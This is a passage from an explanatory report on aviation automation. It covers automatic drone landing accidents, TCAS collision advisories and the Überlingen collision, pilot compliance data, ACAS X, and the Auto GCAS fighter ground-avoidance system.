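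Those shares come to about 23 aircraft for human error and 10 for landing. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Young expected automatic landing and other ground station improvements to cut Predator losses by 25%, or about 16 of the 65. Perfect automatic landing could have saved 10 at most, so the other six would have had to come from the other improvements. A Pentagon spokesman later said that ground station problems were behind many of the accidents attributed to human error. Better displays and controls might have prevented some of those accidents even with pilots still landing by hand.

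The spokesman also said that the Pentagon had no Army data for comparison, so Young was comparing the two services using a loss figure for only one of them.

Air & Space Forces Magazine defended the Air Force on the grounds that no automatic landing system was available for the Predator, and the one on the Air Force's Global Hawk was too heavy. The Pentagon had also asked for as much surveillance over the war zones as possible, and the Sky Warrior was still years from combat. The Air Force had already used local landing crews to reduce the signal delay from the United States, a leading contributor to landing mishaps. Some of the 65 losses probably came before that change.

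The Army and the Air Force differed in both software and training, so even complete accident figures would not have separated the effects of the two. A lower Army accident rate could have meant that software lands drones better than pilots do, or that experience in crewed aircraft helps little with drones. An Army sergeant qualified on both of the Army's drones told The Register that such experience was irrelevant.

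### How pilots and software land a drone

Landing leaves little time to correct a mistake, so signal delay and the missing sense of motion matter more than in cruise. The Predator's pilot also saw the runway through a camera with a 30-degree field of view. Brigadier General Guy Walsh, who commanded the wing that landed Predators at Kandahar, compared the view to looking through a soda straw. He told GCN that crosswinds were a particular problem at the end of a mission, when the aircraft had burned most of its fuel and handled like a paper aeroplane. In Afghanistan, pilots could not divert to a runway facing the wind 20 miles away, as they could near Baltimore.

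A pilot standing beside the runway landed the Army's older Hunter drone by eye, without a camera, using a control box like a model-aircraft hobbyist's. The pilot could see the whole aircraft, but the controls seemed to reverse whenever it flew towards the pilot, so moving the stick left sent it to the pilot's right. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* found human factors in 15 of the Hunter's 32 accidents. Seven of those 15 (47%) involved landing errors by the pilot at the runway.

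The Shadow's landing system uses a ground radar to track a transponder on the drone and measure the drone's direction and elevation, so it needs neither a camera nor a pilot's view of the aircraft. Software compares these measurements with the planned glide slope and sends speed, pitch and roll commands to correct any difference. If a gust pushes the drone outside set limits, the system breaks off the approach and brings it round for another attempt. Russ Walker, an executive at AAI, which supplied the Army's ground stations, told GCN that the Shadow had flown more than 100,000 missions with this system and that he could remember very few landing incidents it had caused.

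The earlier accident records are less flattering. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* has counts for the Shadow and for three drones that pilots landed by hand:

| Aircraft | Who or what landed it | Accidents | Landing accidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army Hunter | Pilot watching the aircraft | 32 | 7 pilot errors | 22% |
| Navy Pioneer | Pilot watching the aircraft | 239 | 46 pilot errors | 19% |
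| Air Force Predator | Pilot in a ground station | 12 | 1 pilot error | 8% |
| Army Shadow | Software | 24 | 6 system failures | 25% |

Landing-system failures accounted for 25% of the Shadow's accidents, slightly more than the share of the Hunter's accidents due to pilots' landing errors. But these shares can't show which landing method is safer without the number of landings. If the Shadow had half as many accidents per flight as the Hunter, it would have over 40% fewer landing accidents per flight despite the larger share.

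The Predator's low share is also a poor guide, because its 12 accidents are all Class A. The Air Force's list would omit a hard landing that did $500,000 of damage, while the Army's list included less serious accidents. The Army had also only recently begun to classify its drones as aircraft, and had previously treated their accidents like those of ground vehicles.

One failure of the Shadow's landing system led the crew to lose control of a second aircraft. After the first drone crashed, the crew sent a command to stop its engine, but its damaged antenna could not receive it. The same ground station then took control of another Shadow that was approaching to land. The station's software still held the old command and sent it to the second drone, which also crashed.

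The Army's later mishap record contains no evidence that automatic landing kept human error low. Koch (2021), in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety*, reported that the Shadow's rate of Class B and C mishaps nearly doubled over five years, while its annual flying fell from 77,286 hours to about 30,700. Human error accounted for 40% of Shadow mishaps in fiscal years 2019 to 2021, up from 17% in the three years before. The Gray Eagle's five-year average was 41%, compared with the Pentagon's figure of 36% for the hand-landed Predator, although the Gray Eagle's figure includes less serious mishaps.

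None of the four human errors that Koch describes was a landing error. One crew disregarded an ice warning before takeoff. Another failed to load the terrain data, and its drone flew into the ground. Koch picked these examples to teach crews about safety, so they can't show that landing errors had disappeared. But they fit a pattern in which people remain responsible for the settings and checks that automation depends on.

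### The Watchkeeper accidents

The most detailed evidence of how automatic landing fails comes from the Watchkeeper, a British Army surveillance drone made by Thales. Five of the 54 in the fleet crashed between 2014 and 2018, three of them while landing or just afterwards.

A drone that lands by itself has to detect that it is on the ground, because its next actions would be dangerous in the air. Once it lands, the Watchkeeper, for example, pushes its nose down to press the front wheel onto the runway for steering. Its forerunner, the Hermes 450, detected the ground with a mechanical switch on the landing gear. Some of those switches had failed, and rough airstrips were likely to damage them, so Thales used software instead in the Watchkeeper.

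The Defence Safety Authority's *Watchkeeper 006* (2016), an official inquiry, sets out the logic. Once laser altimeters under the fuselage read less than one metre, the software looks for a touchdown. It registers one when this condition holds for a tenth of a second:

$$a-q>7$$

Here $a$ is roughly the extra vertical acceleration beyond normal gravity, in metres per second squared, and $q$ is the rate at which the nose is rising, in degrees per second. A real touchdown jolts the aircraft upwards and drops its nose, which makes $a$ positive and $q$ negative. But if the nose drops fast enough, the condition holds even without a jolt.

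The first Watchkeeper crashed at West Wales Airport in October 2014. The crew worried that a wet runway would cause false altimeter readings and make the software abandon the landing, so they selected "master override", which disables every automatic abort. If the altimeters then disagree, the software ignores their readings and starts checking for touchdown at 20 metres instead of one. In turbulence, the software registered a landing while the drone was still 10 to 15 feet up, and the drone dived into the ground. The crew's display showed that it had landed, and they learned of the crash only from a radio call, FlightGlobal reported.

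The second crash came in November 2015 at Boscombe Down, in fog that cut visibility to 200 metres. The landing radar was out of order, so the drone was using GPS. While it was still more than 300 feet up, its lasers reflected off cloud and gave height readings of less than a metre. The software started checking for a touchdown and abandoned the approach when the landing was not complete within 2.8 seconds. The same thing happened on the next attempt.

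The crew's screen showed "land status timeout", which gave little hint of a false altimeter reading. They selected master override and tried again. This time the drone dropped its nose to reach the glide slope. That movement met the touchdown condition, so at 325 feet the software recorded the drone as on the ground. The drone kept flying a normal approach for almost a minute more. At 23 feet, where it should have slowed its descent, it pushed its nose down for steering and hit the runway at a 35-degree angle. No one was hurt.

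The software had the wrong height for the drone, but it correctly abandoned the first two approaches. The crew also had time to investigate, because the drone had taken off with fuel for about 14 hours and had flown for less than five. However, darkness was approaching and the ground team lacked recent practice at night. Thales recommended master override for cases where another attempt would put people at greater risk.

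The Defence Safety Authority blamed the cloud, the use of laser readings so far from the ground, and flawed software logic. The drone also had height readings from GPS and air pressure, but the software did not check the laser readings against either when it began using the lasers. Air Marshal Dick Garwood, the authority's head, warned that continuing to fly with the same logic carried an "undefined safety risk", according to The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016).

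A pilot relying on a camera would have been very unlikely to land in that fog either, so the crash is weak evidence for landing by hand. The override turned off every protection at once, including the one that had just worked twice, and the crash is stronger evidence against that kind of override.

In June 2018 the software made the opposite error when a Watchkeeper touched down too far along the runway. It did not register the landing and powered up the engine to go round again. The pilot cut the engine at 12 metres, and the drone glided into a tree near a school, Forces News reported. The pilot interrupted a climb that might have been harmless, as happened in the 2016 Reaper crash in Nevada.

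The other two Watchkeepers were lost over Cardigan Bay in 2017, not while landing, so they aren't evidence against automatic landing. But the inquiries into them are relevant to how well people could supervise the system. Janes, a defence publication, reported that Lieutenant General Richard Felton, the safety authority's former head, had said Thales and the Ministry of Defence did not fully understand how the Watchkeeper worked. Felton also thought it was too complex for its crews.

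American drones had failed in similar ways years earlier. *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams, 2006) describes a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, that was hovering at 500 feet in 2000 when damaged antennas gave its height as two feet. When commanded to land, it descended two feet, registered a landing and shut off its engine. A Global Hawk landed safely but ran off the runway while taxiing, because planning software had set a speed of 155 knots between two points on the ground. The software was meant to use that speed for descents, and its developers had not expected two taxi points to differ so much in height. In both cases the software worked as designed in a situation its designers had not foreseen.

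### The Air Force changes its practice

Following one type of drone as its operator switched from hand-flown to automatic landing would be a better test than comparing the Army with the Air Force. The Air Force has made that switch with the Reaper. General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, reported in *USAF Completes First Auto-Land Using MQ-9 BLOCK 5* (2018) that the Air Force completed its first automatic Reaper landing on 7 August 2018 and its first automatic takeoff two days later. The company then raised the system's crosswind limits and demonstrated a landing by satellite at an airfield with no ground station, as it announced in *GA-ASI Demonstrates Automatic Takeoff and Landing Enhancements* (2020).

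Operational test pilots first used the system in February 2021, at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. According to Rio Rosado's *556th TES successfully launch, land first Creech AFB ATLC test* (2021), the pilot starts a planned flight profile and monitors it. People still had to design the landing pattern around the mountains near the base.

At first, a Reaper had to be on the runway while its crew marked the reference points for the landing software. In July 2021, a crew in Nevada landed one by satellite at two bases in New Mexico, marking the points from images instead. In one case, the images came from the drone's targeting camera. Air Force Reserve Command's *MQ-9 Agile Combat Employment* describes this as a way to use airfields that no Reaper has visited. Marking points from images also makes the landing depend on how accurately the crew marks them.

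None of these accounts gives accident figures from before and after the change. An undated General Atomics release, *Predator B Demonstrates Automatic Takeoff and Landing Capability*, claimed that automatic landing significantly reduced landing incidents, but its evidence was 106 successful company landings. The Air Force made the change mainly to make deployments smaller.

The yearly accident totals are too small to show whether automatic landing is safer. Air Force drones have about six Class A mishaps a year. If 15% happen at landing, as with the Predator, that is about one a year, and even eliminating it would be hard to distinguish from normal variation. If the landing accident rate stayed the same, three years without one would still happen by chance about 7% of the time. A proper comparison would need the number of landing accidents of every class, along with the number of hand-flown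 and automatic landings.

The change has been slow. The Reaper's first automatic landing for the Air Force came nine years after Young's criticism. In 2021 the lead test pilot expected the aircraft to be physically capable of automatic operation by satellite before the end of that year. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that by 2023 the wing that trains Reaper crews was certifying all its students on automatic takeoff and landing in a simulator. The wing planned to certify them all in live flight too but gave no date.

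## Collision warnings that outrank the controller: TCAS and Überlingen

A drone crew can cancel an automatic landing whenever they distrust the software, but airline pilots have much less freedom when their aircraft is about to hit another. International rules require them to follow their onboard collision warning system, TCAS, even if an air traffic controller orders the opposite or they can see the other aircraft and would rather avoid it by eye.

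Large airliners have to carry a computer called the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). When it predicts a possible collision, it gives the pilots a resolution advisory (RA), an order such as "climb", "descend" or "level off". TCAS is not AI, and in most aircraft the pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves.

### How TCAS works

TCAS relies on transponders, the radios with which aircraft answer radar. It sends out its own queries, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply with their altitude. The delay before a reply gives the distance to the other aircraft, and the change between replies gives the closing speed. Dividing one by the other gives the time left until the two are closest:

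$$\text{time to closest approach}=\frac{\text{range}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

TCAS measures danger in seconds, which gives pilots the same time to respond at any closing speed. A 35-second warning comes when two airliners are 8.75 nautical miles apart if they are closing at 900 knots, and 2.9 nautical miles apart if they are closing at 300. This method fails when aircraft drift together slowly. At a closing speed of 20 knots, a 20-second warning would come when they were about 200 metres apart, so TCAS has a distance limit too. Close to the ground, it alerts at about 20 seconds or 0.3 nautical miles, whichever comes first, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the American accident investigators' report on a collision in Washington.

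TCAS usually first issues a traffic advisory, the spoken words "traffic, traffic", which prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, which never calls for a turn because TCAS measures the other aircraft's bearing too roughly to determine its heading. If both aircraft carry the system, their computers coordinate by radio so that one crew is ordered to climb and the other to descend.

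### Why half a pair is worse than none

The paired orders work well if both crews follow them, and reasonably well if one crew does nothing. They fail if one crew obeys and the other does the opposite of its order.

The international standard assumes that a pilot starts to respond within five seconds and then accelerates the aircraft up or down at a quarter of the force of gravity, as Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, explain. The usual order is to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. With 35 seconds of warning, a pilot who responds like this moves the aircraft about 710 feet. For two aircraft that start level at the same altitude, the possible outcomes are:

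| What the crews do | Vertical gap when they pass |
|---|---|
| Both obey TCAS | 1,420 feet |
| One obeys TCAS, the other stays level | 710 feet |
| Both ignore TCAS, and one descends for the controller | 710 feet |
| One descends for TCAS, the other descends for the controller | None |

The controller's instruction in the last row would have separated the aircraft if the other crew had ignored TCAS. So whether a pilot should obey it depends both on who is more likely to be right and on what the other crew does in the same few seconds. The earlier formula, for disagreements between one person and one machine, includes only the first factor.

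### A near miss in Japan

On 31 January 2001, a Japanese controller cleared a Boeing 747 to climb through the altitude where a DC-10 was cruising. *Near collision over Yaizu* (ACAS II Bulletin, 2022) reports that the controller noticed the conflict when the aircraft were about 10 miles apart and told the 747 to descend. At the same moment, TCAS instructed the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend.

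The 747's pilot could see the DC-10's vapour trail, judged that descending would work and believed the controller had taken the whole situation into account. The DC-10's crew followed TCAS. For about half a minute the two aircraft, carrying 677 people in total, descended towards each other in excellent visibility, with each crew watching the other. Last-second manoeuvres left 130 feet between them, about twice the height of a 747. The jolt injured 100 people on the 747, nine seriously.

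If the 747 had climbed as TCAS ordered, it would have passed roughly 2,000 feet above the DC-10. If the DC-10 had ignored TCAS and stayed level, the 747 would have passed more than 1,000 feet below. Following either TCAS or the controller would have kept the aircraft well apart, as long as both crews followed the same one. The pilots' eyesight was less help, because investigators found it practically impossible to judge another aircraft's motion correctly at high speed and altitude until that aircraft is very close.

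### Überlingen

Seventeen months later, the same sequence of events killed 71 people. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 freighter bound for Brussels were both at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Zurich's control centre was responsible for both aircraft, and one controller was working alone there because a colleague had gone to rest.

The German investigators' appendices, *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, give the timing to the second:

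| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 38 | The Tupolev starts to descend |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend, and the 757 descends |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS orders the 757 to descend faster |
| 13 | The 757's crew tell the controller that they are in a TCAS descent |
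| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend seven seconds before TCAS told them to climb, and they had already begun descending when the advisory came. One of them pointed out that TCAS was saying "climb", and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who did not know what TCAS had ordered, then told them that the other aircraft was to their right when it was on their left.

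The two aircraft collided 1,110 feet below their shared cruising altitude. If the 757's crew had also ignored TCAS and stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed more than 1,000 feet beneath them.

In *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigation bureau (BFU) named two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against their TCAS advisory. The bureau also blamed the Swiss air traffic service for tolerating single-controller night shifts for years, and the authorities for incomplete and partly contradictory TCAS rules. These rules did not make clear to the Tupolev's crew that descending went against the logic of the system. Regulators and manufacturers in different countries had interpreted the international rules differently, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision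 avoids criticism*.

Russia disputed parts of this in a statement appended to the bureau's report. It argued that the Tupolev's crew could not climb because they were already at 35,500 feet when the controller reported traffic above them. That may explain why they kept descending, but it is a weaker defence of their first decision, because they had left 36,000 feet only two seconds before the order to climb. Russia also argued that the 757's crew could have avoided the collision, since they were on the same radio frequency and heard the controller telling the Tupolev to descend. But they would have had to work out that the instruction concerned the aircraft on their display and then disobey their own advisory, and a system that gives two crews paired orders can't rely on that kind of guessing.

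Switzerland added that a simulation showed the first pair of advisories would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them accurately.

### The rule since 2003

European safety officials knew about the problem before the aircraft collided. Law, who worked for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, was already preparing *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), which describes five incidents in which a poor response to an advisory made matters worse. In one of them, a controller's instruction contradicted the advisory.

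In October 2002 the German investigators asked ICAO to require pilots to follow TCAS advisories even when controllers contradict them (Johnson, 2004, *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report*). ICAO changed its provisions in 2003, and a pilot now follows the advisory if it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

ICAO could also have ended the ambiguity by telling every crew to follow the controller, which would have worked in both accidents. But TCAS exists for cases in which the controller has already missed a conflict. If the controller had priority, a crew following an advisory would have to reverse whenever a late, contradictory instruction arrived, while the other crew kept following its own advisory. TCAS also reassesses its advice every second and issues advisories to both crews at once, whereas a controller speaks to one crew at a time. At Überlingen, the controller had to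 repeat the instruction because nobody had acknowledged it.

Pilots may refuse an advisory if following it would clearly endanger the aircraft, for example because the ground is too close, the aircraft cannot climb fast enough or a more urgent alarm is sounding. European guidance does not let them refuse just because they can see the other aircraft, although American guidance has allowed a crew to rely on a definite sighting. The ban on flying against an advisory is stricter than the duty to follow it, because a crew that does nothing still leaves the other aircraft room to escape (see the table above).

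### How often pilots obey

Pilots have not always obeyed TCAS, even when the rule was clear. In June 2011, nine years after Überlingen, a business jet over Switzerland followed a controller's clearance to descend while its TCAS was ordering a climb. It passed an airliner with 50 feet of vertical separation and 0.6 nautical miles of horizontal separation. Both of the jet's pilots were managers at their company, and investigators could not explain why they descended.

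Cases like this show that crews sometimes disobey TCAS, but not how often. Michalski and Drozdowski tried to measure the rate for EUROCONTROL, using a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace that covered more than nine million flight hours. When TCAS issues an advisory, the transponder reports it to ground radar, so they could compare each advisory with what the aircraft did next. They excluded advisories shorter than eight seconds, which may end before a pilot can respond, leaving 1,176.

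Their first method compares the aircraft's actual vertical speed with the one TCAS ordered, at a fixed time after the advisory. At eight seconds, it classed only 38% of responses as correct and 34% as opposite to the order. The international federations of pilots and controllers, IFALPA and IFATCA, expressed alarm at these figures in *TCAS Needs Your Help!*.

The share of opposite responses is mostly an artefact of the method. About two thirds of the advisories were orders to level off, which typically go to aircraft climbing or descending fast towards their assigned altitude. A typical climb rate in these cases is 2,100 feet per minute. The standard allows the pilot five seconds to react, and three seconds of the expected acceleration then reduce the climb rate by about 1,450 feet per minute. The aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute at that point, so the method can count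 a correct response as the opposite of what TCAS ordered.

After criticism of the first edition, the researchers added a second method. It allows for reaction time and acceleration, and it counts a response as opposite only if the vertical speed changed in the wrong direction. The two methods compare as follows:

| Method and time after the advisory | Correct | Too weak or none | Opposite | Excessive |
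|---|---|---|---|---|
| First method, 8 seconds | 38% | 24% | 34% | 5% |
| First method, 12 seconds | 55% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| First method, 16 seconds | 58% | 11% | 11% | 20% |
| Second method, 8 seconds | 55% | 40% | 1% | 4% |
| Second method, 12 seconds | 54% | 34% | 1% | 11% |

The later rows include only advisories that lasted at least that long, so the rows don't cover exactly the same events. Even so, under the first method, many pilots who looked disobedient after eight seconds had levelled off by 12 or 16, while others had overshot in the ordered direction. Michalski and Drozdowski think the first method may overcount opposite responses, and recommend checking it against flight recorders.

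By the second method, crews still responded poorly to orders to climb or descend, which usually signal more danger than an order to level off. After eight seconds, 29% of crews were following a climb order properly and 34% a descend order. Almost a quarter had not responded at all. Extra time did not help much, and under either method, crews never correctly followed more than about a third of these orders.

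Disobeying the orders reduced the gap between aircraft, though the samples are tiny. Among close encounters, the four crews who followed a descend order under the first method passed an average of 407 feet above or below the other aircraft. The 12 who responded too weakly averaged 295 feet. One crew who responded too weakly to a climb order came within 24 feet vertically and within a nautical mile horizontally of the other aircraft.

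### Why pilots report far less disobedience

Pilots report much less disobedience. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) surveyed 3,800 pilots from 90 countries and estimated that crews do not follow about 11% of advisories. Earlier estimates ranged from 1%, based on a keyword search of incident reports, to 35%, based on data that counted every wrong vertical speed as noncompliance.

The figures probably differ partly because of what counts as disobedience. A pilot who climbs at 900 feet per minute instead of 1,500 will remember obeying, while the radar record shows a weak response. Under the second radar method, pilots didn't respond or did the opposite in about 10% of cases, close to the survey's 11%. The match may be partly luck, because the survey included very short advisories and relied on volunteers' memories of the past five years. But it suggests that pilots make no useful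 response to about one advisory in ten, and that most of the other failures are slow or weak responses.

Lack of practice may partly explain why pilots fly advisories slowly. In the first edition of the radar data, *What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) counted one advisory every 6,567 flight hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every eight years.

*TCAS RA Survey*, a summary on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, lists the reasons pilots gave for not following an advisory. In 45% of cases, they had seen the other aircraft and decided to avoid it by eye or to carry on. In 15%, the advisory ended before they could respond, and in 11% they were too close to the ground. About 38% of the reasons were legitimate. Visual sighting made up about 70% of the reasons that were not legitimate.

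Obeying an unnecessary TCAS advisory does little harm compared with a collision, but it is understandable that pilots trust their eyes instead. TCAS often orders a crew to level off when both aircraft would have stopped 1,000 feet apart anyway, so crews learn that most advisories come when there is no real danger. Seeing the other aircraft does not make it safe to ignore TCAS, however, since the Japanese pilots had a clear view of each other throughout their descent. A pilot may also be looking at the wrong aircraft. FlightGlobal reported that IFALPA had warned crews not to assume that the aircraft they see outside is the one on the display.

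### Designing for pilots who disobey

Engineers can make it less dangerous for a crew to disobey TCAS. The version in the Japanese near miss could not reverse its orders in that situation. Version 7.1, which Europe now requires, checks whether each aircraft is responding. If one crew flies the wrong way, TCAS reverses the order to the crew who obeyed, for example with "climb, climb NOW". It does this only if at least 10 seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least four remain before the aircraft are closest. At Überlingen, the collision came 36 seconds after the first advisory, so TCAS would have had about 22 seconds in which to reverse the order.

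A reversal of this kind helped in November 2011, when the crew of a Finnair Boeing 757 kept descending against a TCAS order to climb. The crew of the other 757 had correctly started to descend, so TCAS changed their order to a climb. The Finnair crew said they had seen the other aircraft throughout.

Airbus has built an autopilot mode that flies the advisory by itself, though the pilots can still disconnect it. On the ten-step scale from the first section, this moves TCAS from suggesting an action to carrying it out without the pilots' approval. Removing a pilot's five-second reaction time adds about 125 feet of separation at the usual climb rate, and more if the pilot is slow. EUROCONTROL's 2017 study found that this mode was the only safeguard on the flight deck that could limit the harm once a crew had failed to follow an advisory properly. The radar study did not separate aircraft with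 this mode from those without it, so it can't show how much the mode helps in practice.

### ACAS X

The intended successor to TCAS, called ACAS X, replaces most of the handwritten rules with a calculation. Engineers build a statistical model of how aircraft move in an encounter and assign costs to bad outcomes. A collision has an enormous cost, while an unnecessary alert or a reversed order has a small one. A computer then works out, for each possible situation, which advice has the lowest expected cost:

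$$J(s)=\min_a\left[c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,J(s')\right]$$

Here $s$ is the situation, including the aircraft's relative altitude, their vertical speeds and the time left. $a$ is the advice, including the option of giving none, and $c$ is its immediate cost. $P$ is the probability that the situation becomes $s'$ a moment later, and $J$ is the lowest expected cost from that point on. Engineers do this calculation before any flight and store the results in a table for use on board the aircraft.

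Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert a penalty of 10. If an alert would cut the chance of collision from 1% to 0.1%, the expected penalty is 100 for staying silent and 20 for alerting, so the system alerts. If an alert would cut the chance from 0.05% to 0.005%, the expected penalty is 5 for staying silent and 10.5 for alerting, so the system stays silent. People still decide how many needless alerts are worth one avoided collision, by setting the penalties in advance.

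ACAS X falls between written rules and AI. The NTSB describes its models as based on machine learning, but the finished table of advice is fixed, and engineers can test it in any situation they choose. Explaining why a particular entry is what it is would be harder. In simulation-based safety studies cited by the NTSB, the airliner version, ACAS Xa, improved safety by 20% compared with TCAS and cut alerts by 65%. The real benefit could be larger if fewer needless alerts also made pilots more willing to obey them, but nobody can test that until airlines fly with the system.

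ACAS Xu, a separate version for uncrewed aircraft, can order turns as well as climbs and descents, which suits drones that climb slowly. If the control link is down, the aircraft's stored routine might make it climb when the advisory is to descend. This would repeat the Überlingen error with no one able to correct it. Giving the advisory priority over people therefore makes little sense for these aircraft unless they can also follow it automatically and put it ahead of their stored routines.

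### Washington, January 2025

TCAS can't override a controller at low altitudes, where its designers have disabled its avoidance instructions. On the night of 29 January 2025, a regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter about 278 feet above the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

The jet's TCAS worked as designed. It gave the crew a "traffic, traffic" alert but no resolution advisory (an order to manoeuvre), because it blocks these below 900 feet above the ground during descent. The crew saw the helicopter only about a second before impact. The helicopter had no built-in collision-warning system. Its crew carried tablets that could have warned them 48 seconds ahead, but their helmets could not receive the sound, and Army pilots did not usually watch the tablets while flying low on these routes.

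The controller and the helicopter crew had little chance of noticing their mistake. The helicopter's instructor pilot twice told the controller that they had the jet in sight, but the NTSB concluded that the pilot had not positively identified it. The controller told the crew to pass behind the jet, but a 0.8-second press of a radio switch in the helicopter blocked those words.

The ban on low-altitude advisories was meant to prevent false alarms. When engineers designed TCAS, aircraft waiting on the ground could trigger orders in aircraft coming in to land. Modern transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but the altitude limit never changed. Some limit is still justified, because an order to descend at 300 feet could kill everyone aboard. That objection applies much less to an order to climb.

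In simulations of the accident, the NTSB found that ACAS Xa with a lower altitude limit would have cut the risk of collision by more than 90%. The helicopter version, ACAS Xr, would have cut the risk of a near collision by more than half even with the jet's existing limits, according to the NTSB's *Overview of ADS-B and Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026). These simulations cover only one accident, so they don't measure how many needless orders a lower limit would produce on ordinary approaches. The benefit would shrink if pilots ignored the orders, and 46% of the disregarded advisories in EUROCONTROL's survey were below 3,000 feet.

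The NTSB put most of the blame on the Federal Aviation Administration, for running a helicopter route close to a runway approach and failing to act on warnings, and on an air traffic system that relied too much on pilots seeing each other. It did not consider the missing advisory a main cause, but it listed the limits of the collision-warning systems as a contributing factor.

There is no deadline for replacing TCAS with ACAS Xa. Standards for the new system have existed since 2018, but Boeing and Airbus would not install it without European acceptance, which came only in March 2025. The United States stopped certifying new TCAS designs in 2022, but manufacturers may keep producing existing ones indefinitely. When the NTSB published its report in January 2026, no airline was flying with ACAS Xa, the standards for the helicopter version were still in draft, and no regulation required anyone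 to switch.

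## Systems that take the controls from the pilot

TCAS helps less when pilots respond slowly or weakly. A few other systems avoid that problem by moving the controls without waiting for the pilot. One pulls an American fighter away from the ground, and another lands a small aircraft after its pilot has collapsed. A third, on the Boeing 737 MAX, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was close to stalling. The fighter system has saved 13 pilots, while the 737 MAX system led to two crashes that killed 346 people. All three follow rules that engineers wrote, so learned behaviour does not explain the difference.

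### Auto GCAS: pulling up at the last moment

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have blacked out in a hard turn, lost their sense of which way is up or fixed their attention on a target. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributed 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent them.

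Auto GCAS combines the aircraft's position and motion with a stored map of the terrain. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. When any further delay would leave too little room to clear the ground, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity), and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot does not have to do anything but, according to Defence Blog, can override the system.

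Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, list the design requirements for an automatic collision avoidance system in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Preventing collisions is the system's purpose, but it comes last because a needless pull-up could spoil an attack or send the aircraft into another one in its formation. After a few needless pull-ups, pilots would switch the system off and lose its protection.

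To avoid needless pull-ups, the system waits as long as it can. An aircraft diving at speed $v$ and angle $\gamma$ loses roughly this much height in a pull-up at $n$ times the force of gravity $g$:

$$h\approx\frac{v^2(1-\cos\gamma)}{(n-1)g}$$

At 450 knots in a 30-degree dive, a 5 g pull-up loses about 600 feet. The aircraft is descending at 380 feet per second, so a one-second roll to level the wings adds another 380 feet. A system that acted three seconds sooner would start the recovery over 1,100 feet higher, and would interrupt many low dives that the pilot had under control.

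Waiting also makes it much clearer whether the pilot or the software is right. According to Hobbs and Li, Auto GCAS acts only after the point at which a human pilot would have manoeuvred. Three seconds earlier, the software cannot distinguish a pilot who is about to pull up from one who is unconscious. By the time it acts, nearly every pilot who was going to recover has done so, and one who still disagrees with the software is almost certainly wrong.

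The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014, and within four months it had saved two pilots, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Two other F-16 pilots died that November and December after becoming disoriented, when the retrofit had only just begun. The system later saved a trainee from an allied country who had blacked out under high g-forces, as Thuloweit describes in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*.

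Hobbs and Li put the total at 13 pilots and 12 aircraft saved in 2023. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page still gave the same figures in August 2026, so either there have been no saves since or the count is out of date. The count is more reliable than most claims about avoided accidents, because the system activates so late that few of the pilots would have survived without it. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these ground collisions. They account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, so by that estimate the system could prevent nearly three quarters of the deaths.

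### How fighter pilots came to trust it

Auto GCAS took more than three decades of research to reach the fleet. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation to air safety investigators, treats the delay as a case of people distrusting automation. Distrust probably isn't the whole explanation, since the system also needed digital flight control computers. The presentation's other case is a Black Hawk helicopter that crashed in fog at night in 2015, killing 11. Its disoriented crew had set up the automatic hover but engaged it far too late, whereas Auto GCAS doesn't need the pilot to engage it.

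Researchers interviewed and surveyed pilots as the system entered service. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2016) found that test pilots' trust depended on avoiding needless activations, a recovery that resembled what a pilot would do, and training that demonstrated the system's reliability. The simple roll and pull helps pilots trust the system because they can tell at once what the aircraft is doing.

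Operational pilots have had less chance to test the system deliberately. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), Ho, Sadler and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots over the first year of a field study and found that they generally trusted the system, partly because it had saved lives. Joseph Lyons, who worked on both studies, told Air University that pilots had also learned that the system seldom interferes.

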